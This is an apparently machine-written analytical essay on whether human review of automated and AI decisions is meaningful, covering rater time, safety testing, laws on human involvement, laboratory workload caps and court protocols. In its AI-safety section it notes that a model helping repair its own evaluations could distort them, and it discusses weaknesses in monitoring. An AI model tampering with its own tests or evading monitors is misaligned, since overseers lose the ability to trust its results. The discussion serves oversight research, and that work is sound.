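More time would not help a rater who doesn't understand the subject. Google's contractor GlobalLogic used to tell raters to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise" in a field such as coding or mathematics. In December 2024, Android Authority described a TechCrunch report that raised concerns about when Google now let raters skip tasks for Gemini, Bard's successor. Letting raters skip is valuable because a guess looks like any other rating, while a missing rating is easy to see and someone else can supply it.

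Companies can compare several raters' scores for the same answer, but this won't catch a mistake that all the raters make. If none of them has time to check the sources, they may all prefer the answer that sounds most confident, and the model would then learn to sound confident. Mitchell and colleagues see the same risk in training agents on users' approvals.

These accounts are two and three years old and rest on what workers told journalists. They show that some raters had very little time, but not how many ratings were wrong or how much time Google's raters get now.

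### Less time for safety tests

Before releasing a model, AI companies test whether it could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for these tests from months to days (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week in 2025, a change one tester called "reckless".

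OpenAI replied that it still prioritized safety, and pointed to automated tools and tests of nearly finished models. Automated tools can run in a night what used to take a team weeks, so fewer days need not mean fewer tests. But people still have to decide what to test, read strange results and follow them up, and automation does not shorten that work by much. Tests of a nearly finished model are also less reliable if the last round of training changes how the model behaves.

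Anthropic described similar pressure in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the testing document released with the model in early 2026. It says that staff used the model extensively to debug its own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". A model with harmful aims could have used this access to distort the tests, a weakness similar to Dookhan's control over the second test of her own samples.

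Anthropic did not think the risk was significant. It argued that models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous goals, and that it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. The second argument is weaker than it seems, because some of the results behind it may come from tests that the model helped repair. Anthropic deserves credit for voluntarily disclosing the problem. It also warned that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes "they don't fully understand".

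The same document shows why staff judgement is becoming more important to these decisions. Anthropic had set scores on automatic tests below which it could rule out, without other evidence, that a model could do a junior researcher's job. Opus 4.6 reached most of those scores, so the company relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher with the tools then available or expected soon, though some thought it might with much better ones. A separate internal team then criticised the assessment before the chief executive and another senior official made the decision. This is a real review, but each stage needs people with time to think.

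### Reviews before wider use

Testing before release also comes too late for some risks, because a company's staff use a model before the public does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that the company gave to a limited group of employees. The model failed in ways that the tests had not detected, and OpenAI suspended access while it developed new tests and monitoring. This part of the oversight was real, because the people watching the model could still stop its use.

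Replacing human reviewers with AI doesn't remove the temptation to save money on review. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new automated monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. The company could otherwise use that computing power for training or for customers. A manager under pressure could monitor fewer sessions or use a cheaper model, and outsiders would find this as hard to detect as a human reviewer skimming.

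In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to present a structured case for safety before continuing any large reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company had gone further by November, when its *Managing frontier AI risk* described required reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and before public release. Between those reviews, OpenAI tests the model's behaviour and monitors it closely.

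Reviewers make only a few such decisions for each model, so they don't face the constant stream of small requests that wears down a programmer. Deadlines are the more likely problem. A release date, a competitor's announcement or a waiting customer can make it hard to refuse approval, even when the reviewers have only one item to consider. To judge whether the reviews work, an outsider would need to know how long the reviewers had, what evidence they saw and how often they delayed or refused a model.

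Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that companies publish regular figures on how well they oversee their agents' actions. Anthropic included its own first set and said it planned to give access to its internal data and systems to outside evaluators, who could then check the figures against the logs.

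## How laws and courts test whether a human review was real

Outsiders can usually check an AI company's review logs only if the company lets them, but courts and some regulators can demand them. The outcome of a case may depend on whether a person really reviewed the AI's decision. The rules differ on who has to prove that the review was real, what the reviewer must do, and whether it matters how much time the reviewer had.

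### Four seconds per lawsuit

American courts faced these questions in debt collection cases long before AI. Under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a collector may not falsely imply that a communication comes from a lawyer. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a federal appeals court applied this rule to a lawyer who had approved the wording of form letters bearing his signature but had not looked at the debtors' files. Courts now ask whether the lawyer was "meaningfully involved", which means that the lawyer formed a professional judgement about the individual case.

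*Bock v. Pressler & Pressler* concerned a lawsuit that a New Jersey law firm had filed against Daniel Bock over an unpaid debt. The firm's records showed that its lawyer spent about four seconds reviewing the complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. He reviewed 673 complaints that day. The firm argued that its software and clerical staff had already checked the data. In 2014 Judge Kevin McNulty ruled for Bock. He reasoned that a lawyer who signs a complaint implies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the claim, and that four seconds was not enough time to make one. He did not set a minimum review time.

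An appeals court set aside McNulty's judgment after the Supreme Court held in another case, in 2016, that people who sue in federal court must show a concrete injury, even if a company has broken a law meant to protect them. The appeals court told McNulty to consider whether Bock had suffered one. He decided in 2017 that Bock had, but the appeals court had not ruled on whether a four-second review was enough. The Supreme Court tightened the injury requirement again in 2021, so such cases have become harder to bring.

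A regulator does not face that obstacle. In 2014 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia law firm that had filed more than 350,000 collection lawsuits in about five years. According to the CFPB, one lawyer signed over 130,000 of them in two years. That is about 260 per working day, or less than two minutes for each if he did nothing else. The firm settled in 2015 without admitting wrongdoing. It paid $3.1 million and agreed that its lawyers would examine specified documents before suing anyone.

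The CFPB lost a similar case in 2018, against the Ohio firm Weltman, Weinberg & Reis. The judge found that the firm's lawyers were meaningfully involved in collection before and after its demand letters went out, although they did not review every account before each letter. Under that approach, designing and supervising a process can count as involvement. That is reasonable for a letter asking for payment, but less reasonable for a lawsuit, which can lead to a court order garnishing someone's wages.

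In these cases the debtor or the regulator had to prove that the review was inadequate. The time spent on a review counted as evidence, but no rule set a minimum. At least for letters, the law targeted only the pretence of review. An appeals court accepted in 2005 that a firm could send letters without any lawyer's review if it clearly told debtors so.

### Decisions "solely" by machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific legislation. When the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

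The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person who changes nothing. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) recounts that the researcher Ben Wagner called this "quasi-automation" in 2019 and warned that rules on automated decisions might not apply if a human rubber-stamped the decisions. European data protection authorities had tried to close this gap in 2018 with guidance that a token gesture does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

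In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

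An override rate can therefore become legal evidence. If a bank employee signs every refusal but almost never departs from the score, the credit agency may be the one making the decision. The Court did not specify how often a bank must depart from the score before it no longer draws strongly on it.

Drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud challenged the company's human review in court. Uber said that specialist staff had examined the software's warnings, and that two employees had to agree before it removed a driver. An Amsterdam district court accepted this in 2021, but the city's appeal court rejected it in April 2023 and treated the human involvement as little more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, or shown that anyone had talked to the drivers.

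The two courts disagreed mainly about how much Uber had to show. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to show that it complies. Only Uber knew what its staff did with each warning, so a driver could hardly have proved that two employees in another country had not thought about his case.

### Article 14 and the second pair of eyes

The EU's AI Act regulates the system's design as well as the decision. Under Article 14, the supplier of a high-risk AI system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret and disregard its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

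Neither article mentions time or caseload. A court could interpret "support" to include enough staff. But a supplier could satisfy Article 14 by providing an excellent review screen, and a customer could then give each reviewer only ten seconds to look at it.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a public place. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if it would be disproportionate, so the rule might not apply where a false match does the most harm.

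Whether a second person helps depends on what "separately" means in practice. If both people compare the same two photographs, they can both mistake a resemblance for a match, much as the three Maryland police departments that charged Kimberlee Williams did. The rule would protect people better if the second person had to look for different evidence, such as where the suspect was at the time.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and biometric identification, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater*, an April 2026 article about AI in human resources, gives the original date but notes that parts of the timetable were under discussion.

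Britain has kept a version of Article 22. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, is more specific about working conditions. As *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater* summarises it, reviewers need knowledge, experience, authority, independence and manageable caseloads. Organisations should also log overrides and the reasons for them. The guidance is not a statute, but an overworked reviewer can cite it to a manager.

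### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has gone further by making companies prove that their reviewers did not simply follow the machine. Its *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. Human review matters at two points in the law.

The first question is whether the law applies. It covers an AI output only if the output "materially influences" the decision. On 19 November 2026 the state's attorney general adopted rules for establishing this. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text. Under it, the state presumes influence if the AI produced something like a score or ranking of a person and the employer looked at it before or while deciding.

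The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the person who decided independently analysed substantial other information, had the authority and expertise to do so, and "had the time reasonably necessary". In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The employer can probably rebut the presumption if it has evidence of that work, but it cannot if the manager simply hires the top-ranked candidate.

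The US Chamber of Commerce objected to an earlier version, the October draft, which presumed that the AI had influenced a decision when the decision matched its output. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the Chamber that this penalised accuracy, because the presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer independently reached the same conclusion as a good tool. Crenshaw thought this would weaken the incentive to have people review anything.

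The objection is partly right, because agreement with an accurate tool proves nothing. But the employer can rebut the presumption, and if it fails, it must inform rejected applicants and offer them a review. Failing to rebut the presumption does not establish that the employer discriminated against anyone. A more serious weakness is that the adopted rules accept a decision that differs from the AI's output as evidence of independence. An employer could produce such evidence by occasionally overriding the AI at random.

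The rule may also change where review happens. Suppose an employer rejects 500 applicants. Spending a documented ten minutes on each would take 83 hours. If the employer instead accepts that the law applies, it can send automatic notices and review only the applicants who ask. If 5% ask and each review takes half an hour, the reviews would take 12.5 hours. An employer that cares only about cost will choose the second option, and most rejected applicants will get no human review, though they will know that AI played a part.

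### When a review is "commercially reasonable"

Human review matters a second time in Colorado when an applicant who has been refused asks for it. The statute requires a trained reviewer who has authority to change the decision, considers the available primary evidence, and "does not default to the system output". Under the adopted rules, the employer has 45 days to finish the review, and AI may not assist in it.

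But companies must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft that the department later revised, listed the factors to consider, including the harm to the person as well as the cost of the review, the company's capacity and the availability of qualified reviewers. A company that had hired too few reviewers could therefore cite the shortage as a reason not to review. The employment law firm Littler expects employers to sometimes have a reasonable argument of this kind.

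The draft limited the excuse in two ways. The company had to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need, such as housing, the state would presume a review was reasonable unless it was impossible or could not change the result.

In another of the draft's examples, a shop refuses a customer a credit card at the checkout. The reviewer only has to confirm that the software worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off. Cigna described a similar check in its defence when it said its doctors compared codes with a policy. Such a review can catch a malfunction, but not a cut-off that makes no sense for this customer.

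The draft's record-keeping rules were more demanding. For each review, the company had to keep timestamps, a list of the evidence available to the reviewer, and a written justification. An investigator could use the timestamps to find the four-second reviews without a lawsuit. Reviewers had to write the justification whether they approved or overrode the output, so overriding would not take more paperwork than approving. *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater* describes an experiment with 2,784 people that supports this choice. Participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from company reports, and they accepted more wrong figures when they had to type in a correction for each error they flagged.

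### California's two tests

California's privacy regulations, which take effect on 1 January 2027, apply only when a business uses AI to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that, for a review to count as human involvement, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

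A business that meets this test is entirely exempt from the regulations, so it has a strong reason to claim that it does. Littler warns that the required human involvement may not be practical when AI ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs. Caseload is not part of the test, but a company with thousands of applicants and two recruiters would struggle to show that anyone had analysed the relevant information about each person.

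Senate Bill 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, applies to discipline and dismissal decisions from July 2027. SmarterArticles reports that an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If the employer relies primarily on such a system, a reviewer must corroborate the output with other information, such as personnel records, work product or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it, the employer may not use the output.

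The new law's corroboration requirement is stricter than a right to override. Amazon said in 2019 that supervisors could override the system that tracked its warehouse workers' productivity. Yet between August 2017 and September 2018, it had dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at a Baltimore site with about 2,500. Under the new law, a supervisor's failure to object would not count as corroboration. But corroboration may be weak if the supervisor's own evaluation rests on the same productivity figures.

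The penalty is at most $500 per violation, and workers cannot sue under the law. If the state penalised one in a hundred uncorroborated dismissals, the expected cost would be $5 per dismissal. That would pay for five minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour, and interviewing a witness could easily take longer. An employer may have other reasons to be careful, such as the risk of a discrimination lawsuit, but the penalty adds little to them.

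| Rule | What the reviewer must do | Who has to show it | Whether time or caseload counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US debt collection law | Form a lawyer's judgement about the case | The debtor or regulator who sues | As evidence |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Have real influence over the decision | The organisation | Not named |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understand the system and be able to overrule it | The supplier and the user | Not named |
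| UK guidance | Have the knowledge and independence to challenge the decision | The organisation | Caseloads must be manageable |
| Colorado, before a decision | Analyse substantial information besides the AI's output | The company, to rebut the presumption | The reviewer's time is part of the evidence |
| California, SB 947 | Corroborate the output with other information | The state, if it seeks a penalty | Not named in SmarterArticles' account |

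None of these rules tests how many wrong outputs the reviewer would catch. A company could satisfy any of them with trained staff who have authority, time and good records but still miss most of the AI's errors.

### Whether the mandates do more harm than good

The policy scholar Ben Green thinks this gap undermines the whole approach. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that they assume people can reliably spot an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence contradicts. If people cannot, a legal requirement for human oversight falsely reassures the public. It can also help an agency justify a system that would be unacceptable without a reviewer, and shift blame for errors from the people who chose the system to the employee who approved its output.

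The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls an employee in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Some evidence suggests that people do assign blame this way. *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater* cites four experiments on lending decisions, with 1,801 participants. Participants held a human decision maker more responsible when that person worked with an AI than with another human, by an average of 10 points on a 100-point scale.

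Green's argument is strongest against rules that require only a reviewer's presence or formal authority. It gives weaker support to the claim that human oversight can never help, since people in some of the experiments did catch errors, especially when they judged a case before seeing the AI's answer. Green's proposal allows for oversight that helps, but a government agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then examine and reject the plan.

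Supporters of rules like Colorado's can reply that if a company has to prove its reviewers had time and used other evidence, it has a reason to give them both. Staney, who advises companies on recruitment, says the industry has long tracked how fast recruiters decide but never how they decide. A company that starts keeping records of how its reviewers decide may discover that they have 40 seconds per applicant.

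The reply is more persuasive about working conditions than about results. Companies will produce whatever evidence the law accepts, and a reviewer can paste the same justification into every file. Colorado also asks for evidence about a decision the company has already made, whereas Green would ask for evidence before the system goes into use. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring a company first to show on test cases that its reviewers catch errors, and then to keep records showing that the reviewers still work under the same conditions as in the test.

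### What enforcement has shown so far

The largest penalty concerns a case with no human review at all. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the authority found that software had deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 without any human involvement. It also found that Uber had failed to inform drivers about these automated decisions, according to Hennis's *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026). Uber is appealing and says that people are now involved in such decisions, but the fine does not establish whether that involvement is meaningful.

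The case has also been slow. CNIL, the French data protection authority, received the original complaint, filed on behalf of more than 170 drivers, in 2020, according to its *Automated decisions* (2026). A driver who lost an income in 2018 waited eight years for a regulator to confirm that the company had broken the law, and the case is not over.

Cases about hollow review have produced smaller and less settled results. Apart from the Amsterdam ruling, in which Uber could not explain what its reviewers did, the clearest successes came when a company's own records showed impossibly short reviews or large caseloads. The plaintiffs suing Cigna use the 1.2-second figure in a similar way. A company that keeps no such records is harder to catch if the law requires its challengers to prove the review was hollow, which is a good argument for Colorado's approach.

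Nobody has tested that approach yet. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 over the law that the new one replaced, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended. Staney says the suspension lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. Even then, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a company has 60 days to correct a violation. A company could write a new review procedure in that time, but it could not recreate records of earlier reviews if it never kept any.

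## Caps on volume and rules that halt the process when review is missing

Courts and regulators usually examine a review after it has happened. An organisation can act earlier by limiting how many items each reviewer may take or by holding every item until someone has reviewed it. Either way, a shortage of reviewers causes delays that people notice.

In the hypothetical benefits office, one reviewer can properly check 70 of the 400 claims that the AI system decides each day. If the other 330 decisions take effect without review, the office runs smoothly and the shortage of reviewers stays hidden. If they have to wait for review, 1,650 claims pile up in a five-day week, and the manager must hire reviewers, slow the AI system down or explain the backlog.

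A shortage of reviewers saves the office money if claimants get nothing until somebody reviews their claims. If the office has to keep paying a claimant until a person confirms the refusal, it loses money instead, and it can end the shortage by hiring more reviewers.

A rule that halts unreviewed decisions is easy to defeat on its own, because the manager can clear the backlog by having the reviewer spend 63 seconds on each file. A cap of 70 files a day would prevent that, but without the halt, the other 330 decisions would take effect unreviewed. An office that wants real review of every claim therefore needs both rules, and someone who isn't responsible for clearing the queue to enforce them.

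### A hundred smears a day

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells that a laboratory worker, the cytotechnologist, examines under a microscope for cancer or early signs of it. Most smears are normal. If the cytotechnologist finds nothing wrong, usually nobody else looks at the smear, although a colleague rescreens some of these smears.

In November 1987, Walt Bogdanich reported in The Wall Street Journal on "Pap mills", cheap laboratories whose staff had an incentive to rush. Before 1988, cytotechnologists were paid by the case or had quotas of more than 200 slides a day, according to the pathologist Ann Moriarty, quoted in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010). Witnesses told a Senate hearing in January 1988 that as many as 20% to 40% of results were inaccurate (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

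Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments in 1988. The law's rules bar anyone from examining more than 100 cytology slides in 24 hours. Those 100 slides must be spread over at least eight hours of work, which allows an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for only four hours may examine at most 50. The pathologist in charge must also set a personal limit for each cytotechnologist, at or below 100, and reassess it every six months.

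Little scientific evidence supports the number. In the 2016 presentation *Cytology Workload Issues*, Gutierrez, an official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), attributes it to expert consensus. PathologyOutlines, an online reference for pathologists, lists daily limits of 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia, 32 in the United Kingdom and 25 to 50 in Italy. California state senators dropped a daily limit from a bill under pressure from the industry, the Los Angeles Times reported at the time in *Pap Smears*, but the state later adopted a limit of 80.

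Federal inspectors enforce the American limit by checking laboratories' records. If a cytotechnologist exceeded it on a given day, the laboratory must rescreen every slide that person examined that day before it can pass the inspection. The penalty is fitting because the laboratory loses the time it saved. But Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspects laboratories, told Paxton he had never seen a laboratory discover its own breach. He said laboratories check the daily total but often fail to lower the limit for a short shift.

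Moriarty regards the limits as one of the main reasons smear testing improved after 1988. She may be right, but laboratories also began to test their staff and re-examine old slides, so the effect of the limits is hard to isolate.

### Counting a slide that a machine has searched

In 2003 the FDA approved a machine that scans each slide and picks out 22 small areas, or fields of view, for the cytotechnologist to examine. If all 22 look normal, the cytotechnologist can report the smear as negative. If any looks abnormal, they must examine the whole slide. The FDA allowed up to 200 slides a day with the machine, but laboratories and inspectors disagreed about how to count them. In 2010 the agency clarified the method:

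| What the cytotechnologist examines | Counts as | Time allowed (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected fields only | 0.5 slides | 2.4 |
| Whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 |
| Selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 |

The total may not exceed 100. If 20% of slides need a full examination after the first look, the average slide counts as 0.7, so one person may examine 142 a day. If only 3% do, the average falls to 0.53 and the limit rises to 188. Elsheikh (2015), a pathologist who has studied these limits, notes that some published reports give full-examination rates as low as 3%.

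The method allows more time for difficult slides, but a cytotechnologist who ignores doubtful signs saves time and can take on more slides. As a remedy, the American Society of Cytopathology recommended in 2011 that laboratories average no more than 70 counted slides per person per day. It also recommended that cytotechnologists fully examine at least 15% of machine-searched slides, or twice the share that turn out to be abnormal, whichever is greater. Requiring a minimum share of full examinations makes a cap on volume harder to evade, though a hurried person can still do them badly.

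### Accuracy below the legal limit

The machine's original limit of 200 slides came from a trial with only eight cytotechnologists. The highest daily rate in that trial, 320 slides, was extrapolated from one person's fastest hourly rate, and nobody had examined that many in a day.

In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) tested what happened when the same people sped up. Three cytotechnologists in Indianapolis screened 9,667 smears over eight weeks with the machine's help. They worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for another three. The researchers then asked them to go about 15% faster still for the last two weeks. Colleagues rescreened every smear.

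| | Usual speed | Fastest phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slides per person per day | 88 | 118 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides that received a full examination | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Smears reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Misses found on rescreening, relative to abnormal smears | 3.8% | 7.0% |

Under the 2010 counting method, 118 slides with that share of full examinations count as about 83. That is below the limit of 100, and just below the limit of about 84 that would apply to the 6.7 hours a day the cytotechnologists spent screening. A laboratory could therefore comply with the law and still miss noticeably more abnormal smears.

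The faster workers seem to have become less willing to report doubtful cases. Among the smears they classed as mildly abnormal, the share that tested positive for the virus that causes most cervical cancer rose from 48% to 59%, which suggests they were passing over the less obvious ones.

With only three people in the sample, the rise in misses could be chance. The paper's counts for the fastest phase are also inconsistent. The cytotechnologists' individual totals give an abnormal rate of 8.6%, but the combined total gives 9.7%, and at that rate the fall would be too small to be reliable. But Elsheikh describes a similar experiment with another machine that had similar results. *Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* (2013), a review of three large trials, also points towards a lower limit. Machine-assisted screening was only 81% as sensitive as manual screening when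 the manual screeners examined no more than 50 slides a day and spent at least six minutes on each.

### When the ceiling becomes the target

The federal rule sets an absolute maximum of 100 slides and forbids laboratories from using it as a performance target. Hologic (2021), the machine's maker, gives a similar warning in its manual. Yet Bredt estimated that laboratories give 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists a personal limit equal to the legal maximum. A supervisor who sets a limit of 70 has to defend it to a manager who knows the law allows 100.

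Managers can also push people towards the ceiling without a formal quota. According to Elsheikh, some laboratories encourage cytotechnologists to meet individual "expectations", which are not usually considered illegal because they set no minimum number of slides. The researchers in Indianapolis also used the word "expectations" and told their three participants that they had no quota, but the participants set quotas for themselves. Two worked with a timer, and all three stopped discussing hard cases with colleagues because it took too long. They sometimes could not tell whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier.

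Gutierrez proposed adjusting the time allowed for each kind of slide, within set bounds, based on the person's performance over the previous two to four weeks. This could protect slower workers, but someone who hurried for a month would get a higher slide limit, and their manager would have a reason to encourage hurrying.

The cap raises costs because laboratories need more staff to read the same number of smears. Opponents of the 1988 law argued that higher prices would reduce vulnerable women's access to screening. *Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1992) used a simulation to examine this objection. Cancer can be missed because a test was read in a hurry or because a woman could not afford one, and both are serious harms.

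AI will make that trade-off harder to settle with a cap on slides. The IBMS, the professional body for biomedical scientists in Britain, reports a model-based estimate that AI-assisted screening would cut the average time per slide from 12.9 minutes to 4.0. One person could then screen 120 slides in eight hours, nearly four times the British limit of 32. Laboratories will want a higher limit, and regulators would do better to base it on how many abnormal smears people catch at each speed than on how fast they can screen.

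### Release after seven days

Massachusetts has a rule that halts a prosecution when the defendant has no lawyer. Bar advocates, private lawyers whom the state pays by the hour, take about 80% of the cases of people who cannot afford a lawyer. In 2004, many bar advocates in Hampden County refused new cases because of low pay. The state's highest court responded in *Lavallee v. Justices in the Hampden Superior Court* with what became the Lavallee protocol. If good-faith efforts to find a defendant a lawyer fail, a judge must release the defendant after seven days in jail and dismiss the charges after 45 days. Bar advocates received a large raise after the stoppage, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette (2025).

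On 27 May 2025 many bar advocates again began refusing cases. The state was paying them $65 an hour for work in the district courts. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Committee for Public Counsel Services v. Middlesex and Suffolk County District Courts* (2025) records how quickly the number of defendants without a lawyer grew:

| Date in 2025 | Middlesex County | Suffolk County, including Boston |
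| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 May | 128 | 93 |
| 6 June | 255 | 238 |
| 13 June | 387 | 394 |
| 29 June | 587 | 603 |

By the end of June, at least 27 of these people had been in jail for more than seven days. On 3 July Justice Dalila Wendlandt applied the protocol to the courts in both counties. Each court had to send a daily list of unrepresented defendants to its chief justice, prosecutors and the state's public defence agency. The chief justice then had to hold a hearing before releasing anyone or dropping charges. Wendlandt refused the agency's request to raise the lawyers' pay, because that was the Legislature's job. The protocol could not supply lawyers, but it put pressure on those who controlled the funding to deal with the shortage.

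Later that month the chief justice of the Boston Municipal Court, Tracy-Lee Lyons, dismissed more than 120 cases in one day. Most involved minor charges such as shoplifting, but some involved charges of assaulting family members and police, according to CBS News' *Charges dropped against more than 120 defendants in Massachusetts*. In a third round, Lyons dismissed 39 more, including one against someone accused of a machete attack near a school, according to ABA Journal's *Person accused in machete attack among those with dropped charges*. Prosecutors can ask to reopen dismissed cases.

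WBUR (2025) reported that legislative leaders were by then under pressure and suggested on 28 July that they could resolve the dispute "soon". In early August the Legislature raised the hourly district court rate by $20 in two steps, to $85, and provided money to hire more staff defenders. Many bar advocates thought this was too little and kept refusing cases.

The two stoppages led to two raises, but they might have done so without the protocol. The protocol probably helped, because dismissals drew news coverage that people waiting in jail seldom get. One man held without a lawyer told KVIA that he had lost his job at Target. If the courts had left such people in jail, defendants would have borne the harm of the shortage of lawyers, and the Legislature could have waited longer to raise pay.

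The protocol shifts part of that burden to victims, who cannot raise lawyers' pay either. Some of the dismissed cases involved domestic violence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Massachusetts public defender strike triggers mass release of inmates and case dismissals*. Lawmakers are affected only if the public blames them. To measure the risk to public safety, the state would need to count how many cases prosecutors reopened and how many of the released defendants committed new crimes.

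The protocol is also slow to respond to a gradual decline in the number of lawyers. Suffolk County had 371 bar advocates in 2018 and 283 in 2025. In March 2025, before the stoppage, 24% of the daily shifts for court-appointed lawyers there went unfilled, as did 32% in Middlesex. No judge halted anything, because the protocol begins only after someone petitions the court and proves a systemic failure. It also applies only to defendants without a lawyer, so it doesn't help a defendant whose lawyer has no time to investigate.

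### Limits without money or a halt

Exceeding the old national caseload limits for public defenders had no comparable consequence. When lawyers in Miami handled around 400 felonies a year, the limit of 150 did not require anyone to release a defendant or pay for another lawyer.

Massachusetts limits bar advocates to 250 cases a year, weighted by type, and normally to 1,650 paid hours. For the 2025 fiscal year, the public defence agency raised the hourly limit to 2,000, the most the law allowed. Agencies are likely to loosen a limit when lawyers are scarce, even though overwork is most likely then. A lawyer who reached both limits would have eight hours for each weighted case. But few lawyers reached either one, so the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court attributed the shortage mainly to pay.

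The agency's own staff offices had firmer limits, which protected the quality of their lawyers' work. The Roxbury office took on over 250 more cases in May and June 2025 than in the same months of 2024, and then reached capacity. It could stop taking cases without leaving people in jail indefinitely, because the protocol covered defendants nobody else would represent. The protocol also kept the resulting shortage visible.

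A rule with sanctions can be just as weak if nobody imposes them. Critics of the 1988 laboratory law argued that federal regulators could already have closed the Pap mills under a 1967 law, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Cutting Red Tape on Clinical Labs*. If so, a numerical limit may have helped more by giving inspectors something to count than by adding powers.

### Recidiviz's staged release

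Inagaki (2026), in *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully*, describes how the nonprofit Recidiviz introduces AI tools for prison, probation and parole staff. One tool transcribes an officer's meeting with a client and summarises it. An error could affect the client's liberty, for example if the summary said that the client used drugs when they had said the opposite. Recidiviz limits the number of meetings in the early phases so that its own trained reviewers can check every output:

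| Phase | Most meetings per week | Share that people at Recidiviz review | Reviews per week at the cap | Meetings without human review by Recidiviz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 100% | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 100% | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 200 | 10% | 20 | 180 |
| 4 | No cap | A sample | Varies | Varies |

In the first two phases, the cap ties volume to review capacity. Recidiviz then lowers the share of human review, and a second AI system, trained partly on the earlier human reviews, takes over most of the checking. The tool may move to the next phase only if its error rates are below set thresholds, which become stricter each time, and it goes back a phase if there is a sustained rise in errors. Recidiviz decides beforehand how much to reduce review and what would reverse that decision, whereas most organisations let review decline as volume grows.

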